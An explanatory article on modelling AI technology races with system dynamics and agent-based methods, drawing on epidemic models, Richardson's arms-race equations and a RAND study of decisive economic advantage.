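# Combining system dynamics and agent-based models to forecast technology races

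## Technology races and the two ways of simulating them

A technology race is a contest in which firms or states gain from being ahead in a technology and react to each other's progress. Economists have modelled such contests since the patent-race papers of the late 1970s, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to artificial intelligence in 2016. Most of this work is game theory, which defines a few players and their payoffs and proves what rational players would do. When a contest is too complex for a proof, the usual alternative is simulation, in which a modeller writes down how the contest works and runs it on a computer. The two main traditions are system dynamics, which represents the race as totals that build up and feed back on each other, and agent-based modelling, which represents it as separate competitors that follow their own rules. A hybrid model includes both kinds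 of model, and both contribute to the result.

### What makes a contest a race

In a technology race, somebody has to gain from being ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. Competition for a patent fits this definition because only one firm can get the patent. AI development may have no such endpoint, so they also allow for a perpetual race, in which firms keep competing to stay ahead.

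The gain from being first is an assumption, and it is less certain than it looks. An early firm can lock in customers and buy up scarce chips, data and staff, but a late firm can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may offer no first-mover advantage, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to see what goes wrong when a rival deploys. A modeller who assumes a large prize for being first therefore determines much of the result before running any simulations.

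The competitors also have to react to each other, because two firms that hurry for separate reasons are not racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this reaction through each firm's profit, which rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The paper starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too, answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In the model, when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops.

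States may react in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. This is a conjecture, and there is no record yet to check it against.

Races are worrying because developers may sacrifice safety for speed and harm other people. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete by lowering their safety standards. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize a company for its failures. All three are weaker for AI developers, and a serious accident could harm people who never bought the product.

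A firm with no rivals could still hurry because of discounting (a preference for money now over money later), so haste alone does not prove that there is a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to go fast into discounting, the harm that a firm's risk-taking does to others, and the contest itself.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A lab that sells access to an AI model can spend its revenue on computing capacity, use the capacity to improve the model, and earn more revenue because the model is better.

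The lab's computing capacity is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock fills or drains; here, new chips come in and worn-out chips go out. If $C(t)$ is capacity at time $t$, then

$$C(t) = C(0) + \int_0^t \big(\text{chips added} - \text{chips retired}\big)\,du,$$

where both terms inside the brackets are rates. The lab can stop buying chips overnight, and the next morning it still has all the capacity it had before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats capability itself this way. Two firms each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing flat out), and a firm's capability is the integral of its past speeds. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology exceeds a safety level, which rises over time. A pause in this model removes no capability. It gives safety time to catch up.

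A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes that returns to its start. In the lab, more capacity leads to a better product, then to more revenue, then to more capacity. A loop that amplifies the first change, as this one does, is a *reinforcing* loop. OpenAI's finance chief has described the company in these terms. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt each year. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) repeated the account in August, saying that better technology improves the economics, which pay for the next round of progress.

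The numbers fit a feedback loop between capacity and revenue, but they would fit about as well if outside investors had paid for most of the chips and revenue had followed. In that case, the link from revenue back to capacity would be weak. A finance chief also has reasons to prefer the explanation in which growth compounds. A modeller would need to know where the money for the chips came from before including a link from revenue to capacity.

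A *balancing* loop counteracts the initial change. As the lab signs up more of its possible customers, fewer remain to win, and growth slows. Reinforcing and balancing loops usually operate at the same time, and their strengths change over time. This produces the S-shaped curve of adoption, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens.

The last piece is *delay*, the time between a cause and its effect. Friar notes that a company must commit to large amounts of computing capacity years in advance. Delay can greatly slow the growth a reinforcing loop produces. Suppose the lab orders chips in proportion to the capacity it has, at a rate that would triple capacity every year if chips arrived immediately. If every order takes a year to arrive, so that $dC/dt = g\,C(t-1)$ with the same $g = \ln 3$, capacity eventually grows by a factor of only about 1.8 a year.

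In a balancing loop, delay causes overshoot. A lab short of capacity orders more, orders again because the shortage persists while the first order is pending, and two years later has too much. Friar's remark that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it fits this pattern.

A *system dynamics model* consists of stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. A computer usually solves it as a set of differential equations, in small time steps.

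### Agents, decision rules and emergence

An *agent-based model* simulates individual actors, called *agents*, whose interactions produce the overall result. Each agent has its own state and a *decision rule*, the procedure it uses to choose an action from what it observes. For example, an agent might represent a lab that cuts its safety testing when a rival releases an AI model first. (These agents are different from AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a user.)

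Suppose two labs each test a new model for ten weeks before release. Both follow the same rule: a lab whose rival released first tests its next model for one week less, and otherwise it keeps its testing time the same. The labs are otherwise equal, and a coin toss decides who is first when their testing times are the same. The lab that loses the first toss cuts to nine weeks and so wins the next round. The other lab then cuts to nine as well, and they toss again. With each generation of models, one of the labs cuts a week of testing, so after twenty generations neither lab tests at all.

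Testing collapses because both labs follow the same rule and each reacts to the other, though neither lab aims to abolish testing and the rule doesn't call for it. This is *emergence*, a pattern in the whole that no single agent's rule contains. If the rule were instead "test for as long as the rival did", both labs would stay at ten weeks forever. The modeller's wording of one clause therefore determines whether testing collapses or stays constant.

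A *run* is one execution of a model, and its *trajectory* is the path that the run's variables take over time. In the example, the two labs' combined testing time goes 20, 19, 18 and so on down to zero in every run, however the coins land. In most models, chance makes the trajectory differ from run to run.

Real labs publish rules of this kind to some extent. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement, while The Decoder pointed out that any adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. In a model of the two-lab example, a condition like this could set a minimum testing time.

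Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. The company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification for the February 2026 rewrite was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

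A hurried lab might also cut back on testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside evaluators who depend on labs to grant access voluntarily and who get little time to test.

Still, the rule "cut testing when behind" is too simple. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work over safety, though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A month later, OpenAI withheld a finished model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, about the worst time commercially. A simulation in which OpenAI always cuts corners under pressure would have wrongly predicted a release.

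*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each Unsafe choice paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round ended it with probability 0.2.

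The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. People chose Unsafe no less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent had. Falling behind, which the paper's title leads with, also seemed to push people towards Unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the fullest regressions, the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first-round choice, and then barely ($p = 0.048$).

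A modeller can describe this behaviour with short rules. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern across the risk levels with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. However, the participants were paid and risked only their own winnings, so the board of an AI company may behave differently.

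### Where the two methods came from

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded system dynamics in the 1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell on a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the plants' stocks, flows and hiring decisions by hand and found that the company's hiring and layoff practices were enough to produce the swings without a business cycle. Agent-based modelling has more scattered origins. Thomas Schelling published a well-known early example in 1971, a model of residential segregation worked out with coins and graph paper, but the method spread only in the 1990s, when computing power became cheap enough. Nava Guerrero, Schwarz and Slinger (2016), in *A recent overview of the integration of System Dynamics and Agent-based Modelling*, trace its theory to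 work on complex adaptive systems, which have no central control or fixed structure. The two schools studied many of the same problems but took little notice of each other. Scholl called for joint research in 2001, but Schieritz and Milling (2003), in *Modeling the Forest or Modeling the Trees*, still described a cross-study as overdue. By 2016, Nava Guerrero and colleagues could review a decade of attempts at integration, but there was no agreed definition of a hybrid.

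### Three things to ask of a race model

A *dated prediction* states what will be true at a certain time. For example, if OpenAI's computing capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 5.7 gigawatts in 2026 and 17 in 2027. Anyone can check such a number when the date comes, but it is hard for a model of a race to predict because it also depends on events the model leaves out, such as wars, lawsuits and stock-market falls.

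A *conditional forecast* predicts what will happen if some condition is met, for example that the lagging state will fall a further year behind if export controls on AI chips tighten. Governments mostly need this kind of forecast because it lets them test a policy in a model before adopting it. Fudenberg and Koh's results have this form. For instance, if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. This result doesn't give a date. The drawback of a conditional forecast is that it can't be tested until its condition is met.

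Both of these uses begin with a question that somebody already had. A model can also be used to *search for outcomes nobody has listed*. The modeller runs it under many conditions and looks through the trajectories for something unexpected. Fudenberg and Koh reached a result of this kind, though by proof rather than simulation. Letting firms detect each other's stopping somewhat sooner can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, although faster detection would seem only to help. This can happen when firms trust each other's rationality only moderately, because faster detection lets each firm wait to see the other stop first. Detection has to become faster still before that equilibrium returns.

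A dated prediction succeeds if events match it, and so does a conditional forecast once its condition holds. A search succeeds if it finds a possible outcome that people had not considered, along with a mechanism for it that they can examine without the model. The outcome need not happen. If labs heed the warning and change course, a useful finding will look like a false alarm. A search can also be worthwhile if nine of its results are useless and one is important, a record nobody would accept from a forecaster.

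That tolerance is easy to abuse. A model with enough loops and rules will generate many strange trajectories, and most of them will be artefacts of the code. So the modeller has to show that the mechanism behind a strange trajectory also exists in real labs and states.

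## Choosing what to average and what to model actor by actor

Some artefacts come from averaging, which means describing several competitors by a total or one typical lab. A modeller can decide for each variable whether to average, for example by treating the world's supply of AI chips as one stock while giving each lab its own budget.

### What an average gets wrong

Suppose two labs start with a capability of 1. One grows by 50% a year and the other by 150%. After three years their capabilities are about 3.4 and 15.6, with a mean of 9.5. A modeller who replaces them with one lab growing at the average rate of 100% a year gets only 8.

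The error arises because growth compounds, so the fast lab gains more from its higher rate than the slow lab loses from its lower one:

$$\frac{(2-0.5)^3 + (2+0.5)^3}{2} = 2^3 + 3\cdot 2\cdot 0.5^2 = 8 + 1.5.$$

The extra 1.5 would vanish if the labs grew equally fast. Because they don't, the gap widens over time. After ten years the mean of the two labs is about 4,800, while a lab growing at their average rate would have reached 1,024.

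The total's growth rate also rises, from 100% in the first year to 124% in the third, although neither lab has sped up. It rises because the fast lab makes up a growing share of the total. A modeller who saw only the total might explain the acceleration with a reinforcing loop that doesn't exist.

Averaging causes no error when the relationship is a straight line. If the labs added 0.5 and 1.5 units a year instead of compounding, their mean after three years would be 4, the same as for a lab that adds 1 a year. Diminishing returns cause an error in the opposite direction from compounding. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab's rate of safety learning depends on its safety share, the part of its effort (here, computing capacity) that goes to safety rather than speed. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated capacity, and the other half is proportional to the square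 root of the safety share, which is normally 5%. A lab with a share of zero learns at 0.5 times the normal rate and a lab with 10% at 1.21 times, which averages 0.85. One average lab with 5% would learn at the full rate, so the averaged model overstates safety.

Even a correct mean can hide when the first lab crosses a dangerous threshold. Suppose a disaster becomes possible once any lab's capability exceeds 10. The fast lab reaches 10 after 2.5 years, but the mean capability of the two labs takes 3.1 years and the average lab takes 3.3, so a model built on either would predict the danger too late.

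### What each method leaves out

Nava Guerrero and colleagues contrast the two methods in five respects: the state of the system, chance, space and networks, learning, and how easy the models are to build and read.

A stock records how much of something there is but not who has it. System dynamics treats everything inside a stock as alike and thoroughly mixed. This simplification lets the modeller include a wide range of feedback loops, but the method is poor at representing sudden events, such as a merger of two labs. Agent-based models suit questions about who gains and who loses, but they usually cover a narrower part of the world.

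Stock-and-flow models and agent-based models can both run with or without chance. In practice, agent-based modellers usually draw their agents' properties and actions from probability distributions, so unlikely events occur in some of the runs.

An agent-based model can specify who deals with whom, and these links can change during a run. A stock in a system dynamics model is a single total, so it doesn't show where actors are or which of them interact. This becomes a problem when the actors are few or form tight clusters, though some modellers get around it by giving each place on a map its own stocks.

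Both system dynamics and agent-based models can represent learning. System dynamics has a standard structure for an organisation that keeps missing its quality standards and gradually lowers them, which could describe an industry's safety testing. In an agent-based model, each lab can also revise its own decision rule based on its own experience. However, richer learning may add little. *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets* (Choi and Choi, 2026) cites a large economic model in which agents trained by trial and error could end up with fairly simple rules of thumb.

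System dynamics models are usually quicker to build, run and interpret than agent-based models. To build an agent-based model, you need to know how the actors decide and how their properties vary, as well as how the whole system behaves. Modeling every lab in detail also leaves less time to test alternative assumptions.

### The same epidemic in both kinds of model

How much the averaging matters is an empirical question, and the best-known answer comes from epidemics. Rahmandad and Sterman (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, modelled the same outbreak with both methods. They used the SEIR model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed to infectious to removed (recovered or dead). In the averaged version, these are four stocks, and the flow of new infections is

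$$(c_E\, i_E\, E + c_I\, i_I\, I)\,\frac{S}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $E$ and $I$ are the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people, $N$ is the population, each $c$ is a number of contacts per day, and each $i$ is the chance that a contact passes on the disease. The mixing assumption, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, is in the fraction $S/N$.

The agent-based version had 200 individuals, two of them exposed at the start, and the same average contact rates and infectivity. An infected person would pass the disease to about four others if everybody else were susceptible. Rahmandad and Sterman ran the model on five networks, 1,000 times each with identical people and 1,000 times each with people whose contact rates differed. One network linked everyone to everyone else. In the other four, people averaged about ten links. These were a random network, a scale-free network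 (a few hubs have very many links), a small-world network (mostly links between neighbours, with a few long-range ones), and a ring where people met only the five nearest neighbours on each side. The table gives the means for the runs with identical people.

| Model | Ever infected | Day of peak | Infectious at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | 98% | 48 | 27.1% |
| Everyone linked | 97% | 49.8 | 29.1% |
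| Random | 92% | 52.8 | 26.5% |
| Scale-free | 92% | 60.6 | 24.6% |
| Small-world | 92% | 86.5 | 18.1% |
| Ring | 65% | 84.4 | 9.3% |

The methods give similar results when everyone can meet everyone, but their results diverge as the network becomes more clustered. On the ring, an infectious person keeps meeting the same neighbours, many of whom have already caught the disease, so the outbreak slows even though most of the population is still susceptible. Differences between people also affect the outbreak. Sociable people catch the disease early, which speeds up the start, but they also recover or die early, leaving fewer contacts for the rest of the outbreak. In the scale-free network, this cut the share ever infected from 92% to 80%.

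In 2% to 7% of the runs, depending on the condition, the outbreak died out before it reached a tenth of the population. The averaged model cannot produce this outcome because it always generates an epidemic with these parameters.

Rahmandad and Sterman then asked whether the gaps were large compared with the variation produced by chance. The averaged model's peak day fell within the range of 95% of the agent-based runs in all ten conditions. Its peak level did so in six, and its total number of infections in only three. The test is lenient because widely varying runs can hide a large gap. On the ring with identical people, the two models count as agreeing on total infections, although an average of 65% of people were infected in the agent-based runs and 98% in the averaged model.

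Adding a missing feedback loop changed the results more than any network did. When contacts in the averaged model fell as cases rose, because people were quarantined or stayed home out of fear, total infections dropped from 98% to 19%. A modeller with limited time may therefore do better to add a missing loop, such as regulators' reaction to accidents, than to split a stock into individuals.

The level of detail can still change a policy decision. In the scale-free network, reducing contacts spared 75% of the population when the simulated people were identical but only 59% when they differed. If the policy is worthwhile only when it spares at least two thirds of the population, the two versions lead to opposite decisions.

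### A race among a handful of labs

Rahmandad and Sterman repeated their work with 50 and 800 people and got much the same results. But an AI race may have only three serious competitors, and it isn't safe to extrapolate from 50 to three.

When there are only a few actors, chance differences between them don't reliably cancel out. If each lab independently has an even chance of pausing this year, close to half of 200 labs would pause in almost every run, so a model could simply assume that half do. With only three labs, that assumption would be far off in a quarter of the runs, because either all of them or none would pause.

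A single lab can also change the total, and its rivals will respond when it does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes three identical labs, so in its main comparison one number describes how hard they all race. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and a common rule would extend this to 69 months. To find out what one lab could achieve alone, the paper has to model that lab separately. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A model of the industry average could not have produced this result, because one lab's large cut and three labs' small cuts can have the same average.

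Economists have tested a similar shortcut, in which each firm ignores what individual rivals are doing now and responds to the industry's long-run average. *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, 2015) compared it with the full solution, in which every firm responds to the current position of every rival. The two gave nearly the same results in markets with medium to high concentration. The shortcut sometimes failed when the two largest firms held more than 90% of the market, as they do in roughly 1% of American manufacturing industries. Modeling one or two dominant firms individually and averaging the rest usually fixed the problem, although a model of a real industry required four.

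This is encouraging for anyone who wants a small race model, but the repair has side effects. Because rivals watched the dominant firms, those firms could deter them by investing, so they invested more and stayed large, and labelling them dominant therefore helped to make them so. The method also didn't allow a small firm to become dominant. Benkard and colleagues defend this by arguing that leading firms in a typical industry change places only once every few decades. In a technology race, a change of leader is often what the modeller wants to study, so it is safer to model every lab that could plausibly take the lead as a separate actor.

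Lessons about networks carry over less well. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 developers who either always took safety precautions or never did. Skipping precautions made a developer faster but risked a disaster that would wipe out its gains, and the strategy with the higher payoff tended to spread. In a short race where unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the paper's baseline theory predicts that unsafe development takes over when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safe development.

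This conflict was almost unchanged when developers competed only with their neighbours on a grid, but unsafe development became much rarer when they competed in a scale-free network. In the epidemic, confining people to their neighbours had the largest effect. The studies measured different things (the strategies a population settles on and the course of an outbreak), but a modeller can't assume that a network which matters for disease will matter for a race. A network of three labs that all compete with each other has no hubs, so Cimpeanu and colleagues' finding about scale-free networks is more relevant to the many smaller companies that build on the leading labs' technology.

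### A test for each variable

For every variable in the model, the modeller can ask four questions.

1. *Do the actors differ in it?* If not, one number will do. If they do, an average may still be harmless, provided that the variable's effects are close to a straight line.
2. *Do they react to the differences?* In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 1.8 when the players were level. A model with one average player would have no opponent to react to.
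3. *Does a threshold or the leader's position matter?* If danger begins when the first lab crosses a line, the model has to contain that lab.
4. *Are there data on individuals?* If not, the modeller can still separate the actors but has to try a range of values for each.

A yes to the second or third question is usually enough reason to model the actors separately. The fourth affects how much detail is worth adding. Missing data don't make a difference between labs unimportant. In an AI race, the answers might look like this:

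| Variable | Do labs differ? | Do they react to the differences? | Threshold or leader? | Data on each lab? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip production | No, shared | No | No | Not needed | One stock |
| Published safety research | No, shared | No | Only the total matters | Not needed | One stock |
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for released models | Lab by lab |
| Safety share | Probably | If they can see it | Yes, the leader's | Very little | Lab by lab, over a range of values |
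| Small firms' demand for AI | Yes | Hardly | No | Mostly totals | One stock or a few groups |

As the last row shows, a modeller can compromise between one stock and a thousand agents by splitting the stock into a few groups, such as large and small customers. When the answers are mixed, as they are in this table, the modeller needs a hybrid and then has to decide how its two parts exchange information.

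### How a wrong choice shows itself

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model has the right level of detail. Rahmandad and Sterman treated runs of their agent-based model as if they were real epidemics and fitted the averaged model to 200 of them in each condition. The median $R^2$ (the share of variation that a model accounts for) was at least 0.985 in every condition, but the fitting had distorted the parameters to compensate for the averaged model's errors. On the ring with varied people, the fitted model typically implied that each case infects 1.35 others, when the true figure was 4.1.

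The problem appeared when Rahmandad and Sterman added the policy of reducing contacts. In the scale-free network with varied people, 24.7% of the population caught the disease on average in the agent-based model. The fitted models predicted 6.1%. The averaged model with its original, unfitted parameters predicted 19%, so fitting the model to history had made its policy forecast worse.

A race modeller should therefore be suspicious if a fitted parameter contradicts direct measurements, for instance if the "average lab" reinvests a share of revenue that no real lab comes near. The modeller can also check the average without waiting for a policy to fail, by splitting the stock into the leader and everyone else and running the same policy again. If the conclusion changes, the average was too coarse.

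A modeler can test for too much detail by giving all the agents identical properties and seeing whether the results change. In their review of financial market models, Choi and Choi ask when extra differences between agents improve an explanation and when they only add complexity. Most of the models they review are complicated in one or two respects and simple in the others, because a model that is complicated in every respect is hard to calibrate and interpret.

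When an averaged model and an agent-based one disagree, the cause may be their parameters rather than the averaging. In 2002, an averaged model of a smallpox attack on a large city supported vaccinating everybody. Agent-based models by other groups supported vaccinating the contacts of infected people, or a mixture of the two policies. As Rahmandad and Sterman recount, two of the researchers behind the averaged model then ran it with the parameters of one of the agent-based models, including its much smaller population and initial attack, and closely reproduced its results. They concluded that the dispute came from the parameters, not the averaging.

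## Building the stock-and-flow part

Building the system dynamics part of a hybrid model takes six steps: writing down in plain words what causes what, drawing the feedback loops, choosing the stocks, writing an equation for each flow, adding the delays, and checking the units. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for an arms race, published in 1919, are simple enough to illustrate all six.

### Richardson's arms race

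Richardson was a Quaker physicist who began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson cited Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, who believed that arms on one side force the other to arm. Richardson's causal story adds the burden of arms, which holds each country back from arming further, and grievances that don't depend on the other side's arms.

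A drawing of this story has one reinforcing loop, in which country A's arms lead B to arm and B's arms lead A to arm further. It also has a balancing loop inside each country, because a larger arsenal costs more to maintain and so slows further buying. The stocks are the two arsenals, $x$ and $y$, and each has one net flow:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

Here $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, $a$ and $b$ measure the burden of each country's own arms, and $g$ and $h$ are each country's grievances.

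Suppose the countries are identical, with $g = 2$ and $a = 0.5$. If neither reacted to the other, each arsenal would settle at $g/a = 4$, where the burden cancels the grievance. When they do react, each unit the rival holds raises the level where a country's arsenal settles by $k/a$. With $k = 0.3$ this ratio is 0.6, so the first 4 units on each side lead to 2.4 more, which lead to 1.44 more, and so on. Each addition is 0.6 times the last, so each arsenal settles at $4/(1-0.6) = 10$.

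With $k = 0.6$ the ratio is 1.2. Each round of additions is larger than the one before, so the arsenals grow without limit. If both sides start from zero, each has about 34 units after ten years and 128 after twenty. If the countries have different coefficients, the arsenals settle when $ab > kl$, meaning the product of the two burden coefficients is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients.

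The grievances affect where a stable race settles and can affect whether an unstable one starts, but they don't appear in this condition. If the countries with $k = 0.6$ felt goodwill instead ($g = -2$), there would be a tipping point at 20 units each. Both would disarm if they started below it and arm without limit if they started above it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies related equations to a race between attackers and defenders, with a similar dividing line between containment and runaway growth.

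If each country instead reacts to the difference between the arsenals, so that $ky$ becomes $k(y - x)$, the race always settles. In the example it settles at 4 on each side, however large $k$ is. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, Richardson considered this version and judged it inadequate because arms races do occur. The choice between the two forms is less obvious for an AI race, since a lab that only wants to catch up reacts to the difference.

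The next step is to add delays. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give every reaction the same delay $\tau$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,y(t-\tau) - a\,x(t-\tau) + g.$$

For two identical countries, their stability limit simplifies to $\tau = \pi / \big(2(a+k)\big)$, which is about 1.96 years in the example that settled at 10. With a longer delay, the arsenals swing around 10 in ever larger cycles, one side rising while the other falls. An earlier analysis put the limit three times too high.

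A modeller has to decide which terms to delay, because the choice can determine whether the race settles. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible "even if both sides desire it", which seems too strong because the result depends on each country also being slow to notice the burden of its own arsenal. If only the news about the rival arrives late, the example settles at 10 however long the delay. An AI lab knows its own spending today and learns its rival's only later, but it may also be receiving chips that it ordered two years ago.

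The last step is to check the units. If $x$ measures weapons in billions of dollars and time is in years, every term must be in billions of dollars per year. So $k$ and $a$ are rates per year, and $g$ is in billions of dollars per year. A modeller who entered the rival's arms as a share of its national income would find the mistake here.

Richardson tested the equations on the budgets of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. The combined defence spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. If the alliances are alike, the sum of the two equations makes the yearly increase in total spending a straight-line function of the total. The four yearly increases fall almost exactly on such a line. Its slope, which estimates $k - a$, is about 0.73 per year, and the increase is zero at a total of £195 million. Richardson thought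 that goodwill between the alliances, measured by their trade, would just have offset that much spending, and that spending had passed that level by 1909.

The close fit is poor evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other, because the slope gives only the difference between $k$ and $a$. The line would be the same if each country's arms industry had fed its own growth, with $k = 0$ and $a = -0.73$. Smith notes that quite different models can predict the same growth, and reports that later statistical work found only limited support for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

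Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A country in this model can't reconsider how it reacts, because its reaction is a constant.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A model of an AI race needs a flow for capability, and small changes to the equation for that flow have large effects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a common way to model self-improving AI, which is to make the growth of capability depend on its current level. For example, if capability $A$ starts at 1 and follows $dA/dt = 0.5A^p$, after ten years it is 32 if $p = 0.8$ and 148 if $p = 1$. If $p = 1.2$, it becomes infinite in the tenth year. It would be hard to tell from a few years of data which exponent is right.

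In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any job a human can) becomes self-reinforcing. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc of countries rather than each bloc's absolute levels. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Using gaps keeps the model small, but it can't show whether both blocs are advancing quickly or standing still, so it can't include a capability level at which AI becomes dangerous.

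Three of the gaps are in technology ($T$), deployment, meaning how widely the economy uses AI ($D$), and hardware ($H$):

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_T T + \beta \min(D, H)$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \xi + \rho T + \lambda_D D - \theta \max(D - H,\, 0)$$

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \psi + \mu Y + \lambda_H H$$

The first term in each equation is the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each $\lambda$ term is a gap's effect on itself. These terms are negative when the follower catches up by copying or building, but $\lambda_T$ can be positive if better AI speeds up AI research. The leader learns from using AI ($\beta$), and better technology leads to wider use ($\rho$). If deployment gets ahead of hardware, $\theta$ slows deployment down. Some of the leader's extra income, $Y$, pays for more hardware ($\mu$).

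The income gap depends on technology, usable deployment and the gap in ordinary capital, $K$:

$$Y = 0.3K + 0.7\,\big(T + \min(D,H)\big).$$

Capital either adjusts immediately, which makes $Y = T + \min(D,H)$, or follows income slowly, closing 7 to 12% of the remaining difference each year.

The equations contain three reinforcing loops. In the first, technology speeds up its own growth if $\lambda_T$ is positive, which Sytsma calls an intelligence-explosion dynamic. In the second, the "development flywheel", better technology increases deployment, which improves technology further. When $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_D$ are both negative, this second loop makes the gaps widen if $\beta\rho > \lambda_T\lambda_D$. This is Richardson's condition with technology and deployment in place of the two countries.

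The third loop runs from income to hardware, then to deployment, technology and back to income. It matters when hardware is scarce, and with fast capital it makes the gaps widen if $\beta\mu > \lambda_T(\lambda_H + \mu)$. For example, with $\lambda_T = -0.15$, $\lambda_H = -0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, all well inside Sytsma's ranges, the gaps close if $\mu = 0.04$ and widen if $\mu = 0.05$. Even when they widen, the long-run rate is less than 1% a year, which is hardly a decisive advantage.

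Sytsma sorts the model's behaviour into four regimes:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | Technology and deployment determine whether the gaps widen | Gaps widen if reinvested income relaxes the hardware limit fast enough |
| **Slow capital** | Same condition, but the income gap opens later | Reinvestment still drives the gaps, with capital as a further delay |

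A run can move between the columns as hardware runs short, but the modeller fixes the speed of capital in advance.

Because many of the parameters are unknown, Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with parameters drawn at random. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and capital speed, with each run covering twenty years. Sytsma classifies any run with unstable gaps as a decisive economic advantage, and separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's.

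| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps widen, below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
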